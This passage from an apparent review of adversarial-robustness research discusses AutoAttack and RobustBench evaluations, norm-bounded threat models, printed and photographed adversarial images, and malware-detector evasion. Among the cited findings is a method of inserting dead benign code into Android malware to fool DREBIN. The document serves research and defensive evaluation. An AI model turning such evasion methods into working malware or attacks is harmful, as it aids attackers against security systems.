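- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries per image and uses only the model's outputs, so faulty gradients can't mislead it.

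An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack.

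Carlini and colleagues had instead asked evaluators to design attacks against each defense, and considered tests with unadapted attacks to be of very limited use. Running the same attack on every model makes results easiest to compare, but they are most accurate when the attack is tailored to each model's weaknesses.

### RobustBench and the defenses it leaves out

Croce and colleagues' leaderboard, RobustBench, is a compromise between these aims. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each model and accept results from other people's stronger attacks. The lowest figure becomes the model's "best known" robust accuracy. The budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On ImageNet the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

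The maintainers exclude defenses that a standard attack would probably overrate:

- Some classifiers have zero gradients, for instance because they round each pixel to one of a few levels. An attack that follows gradients gets no information from them.
- Randomized classifiers may answer the same image differently on different runs. This makes gradients unreliable, and robust accuracy itself needs another definition.
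- Some classifiers solve an optimization problem for every input, which makes the gradient very difficult or expensive to compute.

According to Croce and colleagues, defenses of these types often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. They promised to drop the restrictions once reliable standard tests existed, and acknowledged that excluding these defenses could bias the leaderboard. The restrictions exclude randomized smoothing, which comes with a proof of robustness but relies on random noise. A defense that works can therefore be missing from the rankings because it doesn't suit the test.

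For the models that qualify, AutoAttack can be very accurate. One listed network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack's estimate is 32.64%, so the estimate is off by at most 0.4 points. But networks trained for certification may be unusually easy to evaluate.

Other RobustBench entries had larger errors. One team modified trained networks by adding an operation that removes small variations in their internal values. On the best CIFAR-10 model, this raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have been a record. An attack adapted to the operation cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model's. On another network, the score rose from 71.07% to 72.08% and then fell to 68.94%. The largest correction among the leading entries was for a different defense, whose score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators tried adversarial examples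 made for the network it was based on. These scores were corrected only because someone designed or borrowed a better attack.

Researchers also run shortened versions of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, which gave accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's. That difference is larger than the gap between the fourth and fifth models on the CIFAR-10 list.

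### The CIFAR-10 record

The table shows the highest best-known robust accuracy at 8/255 among listed models from papers published up to each year.

| Papers up to | Record robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
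| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| Early 2026 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The 2018 entry, Mądry and colleagues' network, has a score close to the 45.8% they reported, so their evaluation held up well. Four models at the bottom of the list have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, and one of them is from a paper at a leading conference in 2020.

Muthukumar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that progress on RobustBench had plateaued, and the figures support this. The record robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by about 8 points over the next four years. The 2024 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, still ranked first in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, the leading RobustBench model dates from 2023 and has a robust accuracy of 42.66%. The leaderboard includes only models that somebody submitted or its maintainers added, so better ones may exist.

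Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that existing methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach human performance on CIFAR-10, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their own best model took a little over 10²¹. They concluded that progress would have to come from better algorithms and network designs, and they had already matched the previous record with 20% less training computation. People score only about 90% against the original labels on attacked images, so part of the gap to perfect accuracy can't close. But the record is still about 16 points below human performance, so wrong labels don't explain why it stopped rising.

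The record is also a poor guide to which ideas work, because an entry's rank reflects both its training method and the computing power used. Two entries from the same 2021 paper both used 100 million generated training images, but the larger network scored 66.10% and the smaller one 58.50%. The 2023 record holder used 50 million generated images, and its successor used 300 million. RobustBench lists each entry's network design and any additional data, so readers can compare similar entries.

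The ranking also does not show how much accuracy on ordinary images a model loses by being made robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) addresses this by comparing robust models with ordinary ones. The most recent robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinary models than early ones did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

### Comparing defenses without a norm

A robustness claim is falsifiable only if its threat model is precise, but the threat model doesn't have to use a norm. When Carlini and colleagues defined robustness formally, they allowed any measure of similarity between two inputs and gave norms as a common choice.

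RobustBench also has a leaderboard that doesn't use norms. It tests every model on the same common corruptions, such as noise and blur, at the same levels of severity, and scores it by average accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 models reach 92.78%. These scores are easier to reproduce than robust accuracy, because nobody has to search for the worst image and no stronger attack can lower them later. But an average can hide severe failures, and Muthukumar and colleagues note that models trained on particular corruptions can overfit to them.

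Researchers can also run worst-case tests without a norm. Muthukumar and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to their projected displacement measure and used the adapted attack to evaluate models from RobustBench.

In 2018, Tom Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that dropped the limit on changes. Defenders had to build a classifier that could tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any picture that human judges agreed was clearly one or the other. Defenders could decline to answer when unsure, but a single confident mistake meant the defense had failed. The claim that a defense makes no confident mistakes is as falsifiable as one about a norm ball, and the attacker has far more freedom. The disadvantage is that people have to check the attackers' pictures.

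Defenses are therefore comparable when they are tested against the same fixed specification, and a norm ball is only one way to provide it. Its advantage is that a computer can check whether an attack stayed inside the ball. This makes it easy to test a hundred models against a worst-case attacker, which neither human judges nor a fixed set of corrupted images can do.

### Whole curves and several norms

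The model with the highest robust accuracy at 8/255 may not be the most robust at another budget. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 16 models with 15 attacks and plotted how accuracy changed with the budget and with the number of attack steps. Which of two defenses was more accurate could depend on either one. Dong and colleagues concluded that a test at one setting is weak evidence that one defense is more robust than another, although most papers relied on such tests.

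Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose replacing the single budget with a score for the entire curve. They tested 30 models under four norms. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied. But under ℓ∞ they report only one pair of models, on ImageNet, whose order reversed beyond the usual budget. The evidence against relying on a single ℓ∞ budget is therefore fairly weak.

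Their score, the Defense Optimality Index, divides the area under a model's curve by the area under a "defense frontier". The frontier is the curve of an imaginary model that resists attacks on each image as well as the best real model does on that image. The area under a curve equals the average size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so the index can be written as

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\text{average of } r_f(x)}{\text{average of } \max_g r_g(x)}$$

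where r_f(x) is the smallest such perturbation found for model f on image x, and g ranges over all the models in the comparison.

In the earlier example, model A has smallest perturbations of 2/255 on half of the images and 20/255 on the rest, and model B has 7/255 on all of them. The frontier is 7/255 on the first half and 20/255 on the second, an average of 13.5/255. Model A gets an index of 81% and B gets 52%, although B is more robust at a budget of 6/255.

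The index thus returns to the average distances that researchers used before they adopted fixed budgets, and it can hide the same differences. It also counts every budget up to the point where no model withstands an attack on any image. Some of those budgets may allow changes large enough to alter what a picture shows, so a model could score higher for keeping a label that is no longer right. The curves are more informative than the index because readers can look at the budgets that matter to them.

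The choice of norm makes a larger difference. The table gives Scionis and colleagues' AutoAttack results for four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images. Accuracies can be compared within a column but not across columns, because the budgets aren't equivalent.

| Norm used in training | ℓ1 budget of 12 | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
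| ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The model trained for ℓ∞ leads the one trained for ℓ1 by 31 points in the last column and trails it by 43 in the first. Designers who want to top the ℓ∞ leaderboard have no reason to care about the ℓ1 result, and RobustBench has no ℓ1 leaderboard.

Reporting the worst result across several norms would discourage this kind of specialization. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten RobustBench models. But the gap depends on the budget chosen for each norm. Doubling the ℓ1 budget would make almost any model's worst case look worse, and researchers have no agreed way to match an ℓ1 budget to 8/255 in ℓ∞.

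Even a single norm and budget can allow very different attacks. With an ℓ1 budget of 4, an attacker can change 4 pixel values from black to white or 1,020 values by one brightness step each. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and tightened a separate limit on the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinary model and dataset, limits of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' original success, while the median peak change fell by 80%. Results varied more for adversarially trained models, and no single limit suited every attack and model. Shirian and colleagues therefore recommend testing a range of limits, which describes each model more fully but makes the models harder to rank.

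## The argument that small-ball robustness is a minimum requirement

Many researchers who use norm balls agree that real attackers aren't limited to them. They argue that this makes the test easier than reality, so a model that fails it is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a lack of ℓp robustness will "almost certainly" imply a lack of robustness in more realistic threat models, but that passing the ℓp test doesn't imply robustness in those threat models. Mangal and colleagues called the norm-bounded threat model a "minimal requirement" for using models safely where security is critical.

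In both statements, small-ball robustness is a necessary condition for security. Part of the argument is a simple proof, and the rest depends on what a given attacker can do.

### What a stronger attacker can always do

Let A(x) be the set of inputs that attacker A can submit when starting from x, and B(x) the corresponding set for attacker B. Suppose every input in A(x) is also in B(x). If A(x) contains an input that the model gets wrong, B can submit that same input. B therefore succeeds from every starting point from which A succeeds, and averaging over the test inputs gives

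$$A(x)\subseteq B(x)\ \text{for every } x\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{error}_A\le \text{error}_B$$

If an attacker who stays inside the norm ball causes errors on 40% of the images, B can cause errors on at least 40%. Gilmer and colleagues relied on the same fact when they said that an evaluation is probably bad if a model seems more robust against a stronger attacker. The argument doesn't require computing the robust error exactly, because B could use every altered image that an attack finds. Even a weak attack therefore gives a valid lower bound on B's success.

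The bound doesn't limit how much worse B can do. With 40% robust error in the ball, B's rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network classified 89% of digits correctly under the strongest attack they reported within its ball, but 0% when Gilmer and colleagues changed the background.

The same result implies that a model that withstands B on 95% of inputs must withstand A on at least 95%. In this exact sense, robustness to A is a "minimum requirement" for robustness to B. But this holds only if B has all of A's options. If A can make any change within an ℓ∞ ball, B must be able to set every pixel value separately to anything within ε of the original. Carlini and colleagues observed that research on adversarial examples commonly assumes such direct control over the model's input, often without stating it.

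The argument also requires the small-ball attacker and the real attacker to have the same goal. Robustness tests usually count any wrong answer, but a malware author gains nothing from making a detector flag a harmless program. If a test finds 40% robust error and half of the errors are on harmless programs, only the errors on the other 20% of test programs help the malware author.

B requires only that an attacker can reach one harmful perturbation per image, not the whole ball. When an attacker can reach only part of the ball, someone has to find out how many of the errors are in that part.

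### Changes that a camera loses

In the earlier linear model, with two inputs, weights of 3 and −4, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker who controls each input separately can move the score by 0.7, using the perturbation (0.1, −0.1). If a blurry camera replaces both values with their average before they reach the model, this perturbation cancels out and the score doesn't move. The attacker can then move the score by at most 0.1, by raising or lowering both values together.

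If the two original values are equal, the blur doesn't change them. When its score is 0.5 from the decision boundary, this model fails the norm-bounded test, but no change within the budget can make it misclassify an input that comes through the camera.

Only some perturbations survive being photographed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone, and fed the photos to the network they had attacked. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive. The table shows the network's accuracy on 102 random images per attack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

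| Attack | Altered image file | Photograph of its printout | Photograph of the unaltered printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many small steps away from the correct class | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many small steps toward the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

A test on the image files would show a robust error of at least 99% for the last attack, so the proof would imply the same minimum for a physical attacker with access to the whole ball. In practice, the network misclassified 40% of the attacked photographs, and it also misclassified 29% of the unaltered ones. The crude one-step attack was almost as effective on photographs as on the image files.

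Across all the attacks and budgets, printing and photographing undid between 12.5% and 90.3% of the successes. Kurakin and colleagues thought that iterative attacks were undone more often because they rely on subtler patterns. When they tried simpler changes on a computer, brightness and contrast had little effect, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the successes of iterative attacks.

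The camera's distance also matters. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) altered pictures of stop signs to hide them from an object detector, printed them on ordinary paper, and photographed them from two distances. At half a meter, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 meters, it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect, but the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs.

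The effect didn't always fade with distance. Lu and colleagues had designed one set of perturbations against a different network. With these, the detector found 47% of the altered signs up close, compared with 67% of the unaltered ones, and 7% from farther away, compared with 30%. These patterns were coarser, which probably made them easier to see from a distance. An attacker who wants to fool a moving car needs a pattern that works over a range of distances.

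None of these attackers had taken the camera into account. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) included both the printer and the camera in the search. At each step they printed the current image, photographed it, and measured the network's loss on the photograph. A computer can't calculate a gradient through a printer, so they assumed that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. This rough assumption was good enough because PGD needs only the direction of each change.

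The experiment used six photographs, five of which the network recognized before any attack. After ordinary PGD at 4/255, the network recognized none of the image files, but it recognized three once they were printed and photographed. When PGD accounted for the printer and camera at the same budget, the network recognized none of the photographed prints but still recognized three of the files. The two searches evidently found different perturbations in the same ball, one set suited to an attacker who supplies files and the other to an attacker who supplies prints.

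Xu and colleagues tested only six images, with one printer and one phone, and acknowledged that their physical attack was still much weaker than a digital one. In a driving simulator, they also found that small patches, with changes of at most 8/255, cut a standard object-detection score from 43.29% to 4.22%.

A model can therefore fail on perturbations inside the ball and still resist an attacker who has to go through a camera. Failure inside the ball is still a reason to suspect a weakness, but only tests through the camera can show how large the weakness is.

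### Malware features that change together

To classify a program, a malware detector usually turns it into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. Researchers call the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of actual programs the problem space. Norm-bounded attacks on these detectors edit the list directly, but a real attacker can change it only by editing the program.

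Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out why this matters. To switch on one feature, an attacker may have to add a function call, and the call needs parameters and supporting code, which switch on other features as well. If δ is the change the attacker wanted, the new program has the features

$$x+\delta+\eta$$

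where η stands for the unwanted "side-effect features". They don't follow the gradient, so they may help or hurt the attack, and for software the attacker generally can't calculate their effect in advance.

Suppose a detector flags any program with a score above 0, and a malicious program scores 1. Switching on one harmless-looking feature lowers the score by 2, to −1, so the detector fails a test with an ℓ0 budget of one feature. But if the code for that feature also adds a suspicious feature worth 3 points, the finished program scores 2 and the detector still flags it.

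Pierazzi and colleagues proved two results about this gap. Their sufficient condition is that, for every allowed change to the feature list, the attacker knows a valid program edit that produces it. If this holds, a successful change to the list guarantees a successful attack with a real program. The minimum-requirement argument relies on the same premise, that the attacker can reach every point in the set. Pierazzi and colleagues thought the premise holds for images, where attackers can change each pixel independently, but generally not for software.

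Under their necessary condition, a real attack can exist only if some change to the feature list, within the limits that real programs obey, fools the model. If a set of feature changes includes everything a real attacker can do and some impossible changes too, robustness to the whole set is sufficient for security but not necessary, which is the reverse of the minimum-requirement argument. Robustness within a norm ball isn't sufficient, because malware authors can also make changes far outside it.

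Pierazzi and colleagues made such changes to Android malware. They copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that are never true, so the added code changed the features without running. This fooled DREBIN, a well-known detector, on every malicious app it had caught, except those on which their software tools failed. It worked just as well against Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features.

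An ℓp measure makes Sec-SVM look more robust because attackers have to move farther in the feature space to evade it. But adding the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app, and the finished apps were similar in size and other statistics whichever detector the attack targeted. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that ℓp distance overestimates the hardened detector's robustness.

Norm-bounded attacks on other structured data also produce many impossible inputs. In network traffic records, for example, the average packet size must equal the total number of bytes divided by the number of packets, but an attack that edits each number separately can break this rule. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, 2021) found that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from leading algorithms broke such constraints in tests on network intrusion and phishing data. Enforcing the constraints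 raised the models' accuracy by up to 34%. According to *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), the gap between programs and their features makes attacks on malware detectors much harder to carry out.

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2020) found that attacks could still succeed when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features, and concluded that constraints don't appear to make a domain robust.

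Norm-bounded attacks also vary in how well they approximate real ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compared realistic attacks, which follow a domain's rules, with unrealistic attacks, which ignore them. For botnet traffic, both kinds changed the features in similar directions. For malware, the realistic attacks changed them in different directions and by considerably more.

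The realistic malware attack also took an average of 45.3 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD. Dyrmishi and colleagues wrote that most research has used generic attacks because realistic ones require engineering work. So a weakness inside the ball may well be a real weakness in a botnet detector, but for malware it is weak evidence about what an attacker can do to a working program.

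### Attackers with few queries or a fixed starting input

An attacker who can submit any image in the ball may not know which one will fool the model. Robust error is measured at the worst point in the ball, which amounts to assuming that the attacker can always find it. Suppose one in a million allowed perturbations makes a model misclassify a certain photograph. The photograph counts as a failure, but an attacker who can only guess at random and is banned after 100 attempts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

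Carlini and colleagues noted that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against attackers who know less, but not the other way around. So a model that fails against a white-box attacker may still withstand someone who can't compute gradients. The failure shows only that a harmful input exists, which that person might find with luck or better information. A cautious designer will take it seriously anyway, because details of the model may leak.

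Attackers without gradients can often do better than guessing. Kurakin and colleagues made perturbed images using one network, printed them, and fooled a phone app that ran another. Such attackers also have little reason to stay inside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues fooled Mądry and colleagues' network in a median of six queries, without access to its parameters, by drawing a line at a random angle across MNIST digits. Robust error can therefore be higher than the error an attacker with few queries will cause inside the ball, and lower than the error the same attacker will cause outside it.

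For an attacker who has to start from a particular input, the implication holds on average. If robust error is 40% and a thousand attackers each receive a random image, about 400 of them will have an image that the model misclassifies under some allowed change. For the rest, no allowed change causes an error. The average could be wrong if real attackers' inputs differ from the test data. For example, the videos that pirates want to stream are not a random sample of all videos.

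A low robust error is much less reassuring when attackers can choose which images to attack. If the robust error is 5%, an attacker with 100 random images to choose from has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that is vulnerable.

Kurakin and colleagues compared randomly chosen starting images with images selected because the digital attack had fooled the network with high confidence. The one-step attack at 16/255 caused errors on 94.9% of the photographed printouts for the selected images, compared with 63.6% for the random ones. For the iterative attack away from the correct class, the rate was lower for the selected images, at 40.0% compared with 51.0%. They suggested that highly confident errors often depend on fine adjustments that printing and photographing destroy.

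### A correct model can fail the test

The proof is about true errors, but published robust error figures include every answer that differs from the original label. A perfect classifier is therefore marked wrong wherever an allowed change alters the correct label, so passing the test isn't necessary for security or even accuracy.

Such changes weaken the argument only slightly when they are rare. If they are possible for a share q of the images, a measured robust error of E still implies a true error of at least E − q. With the earlier estimates of q, a measured error of 40% would imply a true error of at least 33% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but would give no useful lower bound for MNIST at 0.4.

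### The bedrock argument

Mangal and colleagues call ℓp robustness the "bedrock" for robustness to other kinds of change. They concede that some changes, such as rotations and the gibberish strings that fool text models, don't fit into an ℓp ball. But they argue, as discussed earlier for rotations, that methods developed for ℓp balls carry over to other sets of changes. They also cite findings that training a model for ℓp robustness can improve its robustness to other changes, a claim that only experiments can settle.

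Neither reason shows that a model must be robust in the ball before it can be robust elsewhere. An attacker who can only rotate a picture can't adjust its pixels one by one, so the proof doesn't apply. A model could recognize a panda at every angle and still mistake it for a gibbon after a tiny pixel change. "Bedrock" fairly describes how researchers build their methods, but it doesn't support the claim that small-ball robustness is a minimal requirement.

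Mangal and colleagues also connect ℓp robustness to other benefits. It may help a model handle unfamiliar kinds of input, adapt to new tasks, and make predictions that people can interpret more easily. These are good reasons to want ℓp robustness even if no one attacks the model, but they don't show that it is necessary.

### Necessary for what?

People who argue that small-ball robustness is a minimum requirement often conflate three claims: that a model can't be secure against a given attacker without it, that a model can't perceive things as people do without it, and that researchers should work on it first.

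Whether security requires small-ball robustness depends on the attacker. An attacker who uploads image files, has a copy of the model and wants any wrong answer can submit any image in the ball. If all of those images have the same correct label, a model that misclassifies one of them is insecure against this attacker. The proof does not cover someone holding a printed sign in front of a camera, or a malware author.

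Mangal and colleagues report the complaint that the threat model is both too weak and too strong, which fits this pattern. A threat model that is too weak can still set a minimum. But where it is too strong, because it includes changes that an attacker can't make, robustness in the ball may not be necessary against that attacker. Where both complaints are right, a model that passes the test can still be easy to attack, and failing the test doesn't mean that its actual attackers will succeed.

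Security also depends on the system around the model. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a stop sign with an adversarial patch that makes an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign. A laser scanner still measures an octagon, so if the system considers only octagonal signs, changing the pixels alone can't make it mistake the stop sign for a speed limit sign.

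Mangal and colleagues accept that models usually work as parts of larger systems, and say researchers have hardly explored whether a robust model makes the larger system safe. They cite work in which more accurate vision models led to stronger formal safety guarantees, and models tended to be more accurate on images where they were robust. This suggests that robustness can help a system, but not that a system needs it.

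There is a better argument for the claim about perception, and it doesn't assume an attacker. Mangal and colleagues describe a model that labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball. Tennis balls may often appear with dogs in the training data, but no person would use one to tell a dog from a cat. They say such a model lacks "conceptual soundness", the tendency to rely on features that people would accept as reasons for an answer. An adversarial perturbation means nothing to people either, so a model that changes its answer because of one must be relying on something people would reject.

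This reasoning works if the perturbation is meaningless to people. At budgets where people keep giving the same answer, a model with human-like perception must also keep its answer, so a failure in the ball is direct evidence that the model's perception differs from theirs. Very small budgets on photographs meet this condition well. At larger budgets, where Gaziv and colleagues could change most people's answers, a model with human-like perception should change its answer too. Human-like perception also requires more than robustness, since robust classifiers can still label pictures differently from people.

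The most modest claim is that researchers should work on small-ball robustness first. Carlini and colleagues concluded only that working toward robustness in the ball is "a useful exercise". Chandrasekaran and colleagues left attackers who ignore norms out of their study because progress had been limited "even in such a simple setting". Starting with the simple problem makes sense when the harder problem contains it, because any defense that solves the harder problem must then also solve the simple one.

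The minimum-requirement argument makes less sense for attackers who can't reach most of the ball, because researchers can directly study what those attackers do without first solving robustness inside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues praised earlier work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were misspelling suspicious words and designed a filter to withstand this. The filter would still have failed in the worst case, but it dealt with an attack that spammers were using.

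## Whether solving the norm-bounded problem helps with other problems

Some of the researchers who chose the norm ball hoped that solving that problem would help with others. According to Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, the ball in the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy was intended as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might generalize to other problems. Mądry and colleagues expressed a similar hope in 2017, when they called robustness against well-defined attackers "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models".

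The argument that small-ball robustness is a minimum requirement for withstanding real attackers doesn't show that achieving it helps with other problems. A model could withstand small perturbations in a way that helps with nothing else. For example, if every pixel in an image of a digit is either 0 or 1, rounding the pixels would undo any ℓ∞ change below 0.5, but it wouldn't remove a line drawn across the digit.

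Whether robustness to norm-bounded perturbations extends to other kinds of changes has to be tested by experiment. The methods might still be useful for those changes even if the trained models aren't robust to them. If training against the worst case works for rotations as well as for pixel changes, research on norm-bounded perturbations has helped, even if every model has to be retrained.

### A defense that fits only its own ball

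Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, then attacked it with PGD under an ℓ2 limit. It kept quite good accuracy even at a limit of 4.5, which allowed changes large enough to confuse a person. This looked like evidence that robustness in one norm carries over to another.

They also invited other researchers to attack the network within the ℓ∞ limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, ignored the limit and used an attack called EAD, which looks for a wrong answer while keeping a mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms small:

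$$\text{minimize}\quad c\,g(x+\delta)+\beta\,\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The term g falls as the wrong class's score rises relative to the right class's, and a "confidence" setting determines how far the wrong score must exceed the right one. The constants c and β weight the terms, and the ℓ1 term favors large changes to a few pixels. Sharma and Chen designed the images to fool three undefended networks, then tested them on the robust network without using its parameters. The table gives results for 1,000 test digits, counting any wrong answer as a success and averaging distances over the successes.

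| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, confidence 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.70 | 0.42 |
| EAD, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

The PGD result means little, because a budget above 0.5 lets an attacker erase the digit. The EAD images looked much cleaner, and Sharma and Chen judged by eye that they were only slightly distorted. But they didn't ask people to label the images, and by Goodfellow's measurements, an ℓ2 change of 4.19 is large enough to replace some 4s with real 9s. The result at confidence 10 is more convincing, because the changes were smaller on average than the distance between the closest 4 and 9.

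In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) explained why the network had seemed so robust to ℓ2 attacks. They trained a network of the same design on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, then attacked it with ℓ2 changes of up to 2, using both gradient-based and gradient-free methods. Its accuracy fell to 11.3%, barely above the 8.5% of an undefended network. A network trained only on ℓ1 attacks scored 50.6% under the same attacks.

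The first layer of the ℓ∞-trained network had learned to ignore faint pixels. Each of its filters computes roughly

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha\,(x-0.3)\big)$$

for a pixel value x and a positive constant α. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and an ℓ∞ attacker can raise them to at most 0.3, which leaves z at 0. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels to 0.8, where z is well above 0. But PGD can't discover this, because z stays flat between 0 and 0.3 and the gradient there is zero. Researchers call this gradient masking. The network hadn't become robust to ℓ2 changes. It had only hidden from PGD the direction in which to look.

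The filter works much like rounding each pixel to black or white. It solves the ℓ∞ problem on MNIST because the pixels there are nearly black or white and the attacker can't push any of them past a known threshold. Gilmer and colleagues used background pixels or a single random line to attack the original network, and these attacks pushed pixels past that threshold. They concluded that the best solutions to the norm-bounded problem had mostly optimized its metric directly and didn't seem to generalize.

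Enlarging the ball didn't work either. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network at a budget of 0.4, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 11.35%. This is exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network had apparently learned to output "1" for every image. Other researchers later trained models that withstand changes of 0.4, but those models often keep the original label even after the changes have made people see a different digit.

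### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran, Mądry and colleagues (2017) tested whether norm-bounded robustness helps with ordinary changes of viewpoint. They allowed an attacker to rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted the image as a failure if any combination fooled the network.

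| Network | Unaltered | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ training | 98.65% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training | 80.21% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the network far more vulnerable to shifts and rotations, and almost all of the harm came from shifts. On CIFAR-10 it made little difference. The ℓ∞-trained network did slightly better against shifts and rotations combined but slightly worse against either alone, and its accuracy on unaltered images was lower to begin with.

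PGD also worked poorly on rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues adapted it to follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the shift. This attack left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 62.69% accuracy. Trying ten random transformations and keeping the worst lowered accuracy to 20.13%, and the full grid search showed that the true worst-case accuracy was at most 2.80%. The local maxima of the loss that PGD finds inside an ℓ∞ ball have similar values, but many of those for rotations and shifts are low, so an attack that climbs to the nearest one often stops too early.

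Training against the worst case did work for rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues used the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues had used for the ball, but replaced PGD with the worst of ten random transformations. This raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against the grid from 2.80% to 69.17%, while training on random transformations without choosing the worst gave 58.90%. Accuracy reached about 82% when they trained on a wider range of transformations and took a majority vote over several random transformations of each test image. On ImageNet, the two methods together raised accuracy from 31% to 56%.

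So research on norm balls helped with rotations through its formulation of the training problem, but the robust networks and the standard attack were not much use. This result fits Mangal and colleagues' claim that methods for norm balls can be adapted to other changes, as long as "methods" doesn't mean running PGD on a different set of parameters.

### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Training against one kind of change can increase vulnerability to another. Tramèr and Boneh showed how this can happen, using a made-up task from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a 2018 paper by Tsipras, Mądry and others.

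The task has two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1. One input value, x₀, is strong evidence of the class because it usually equals y. The other d values are weak evidence. Each comes from a normal distribution with a mean of ηy, where η is small, and a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak values and η = 0.02, the sum of the weak values has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 97.7% of the time.

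A model could rely on either kind of evidence, and each choice protects against a different attacker.

| The model relies on | ℓ∞ change of 0.04 | ℓ1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The sign of x₀ | Harmless, since x₀ only moves from 1 to 0.96 | Turns 1 into −1 |
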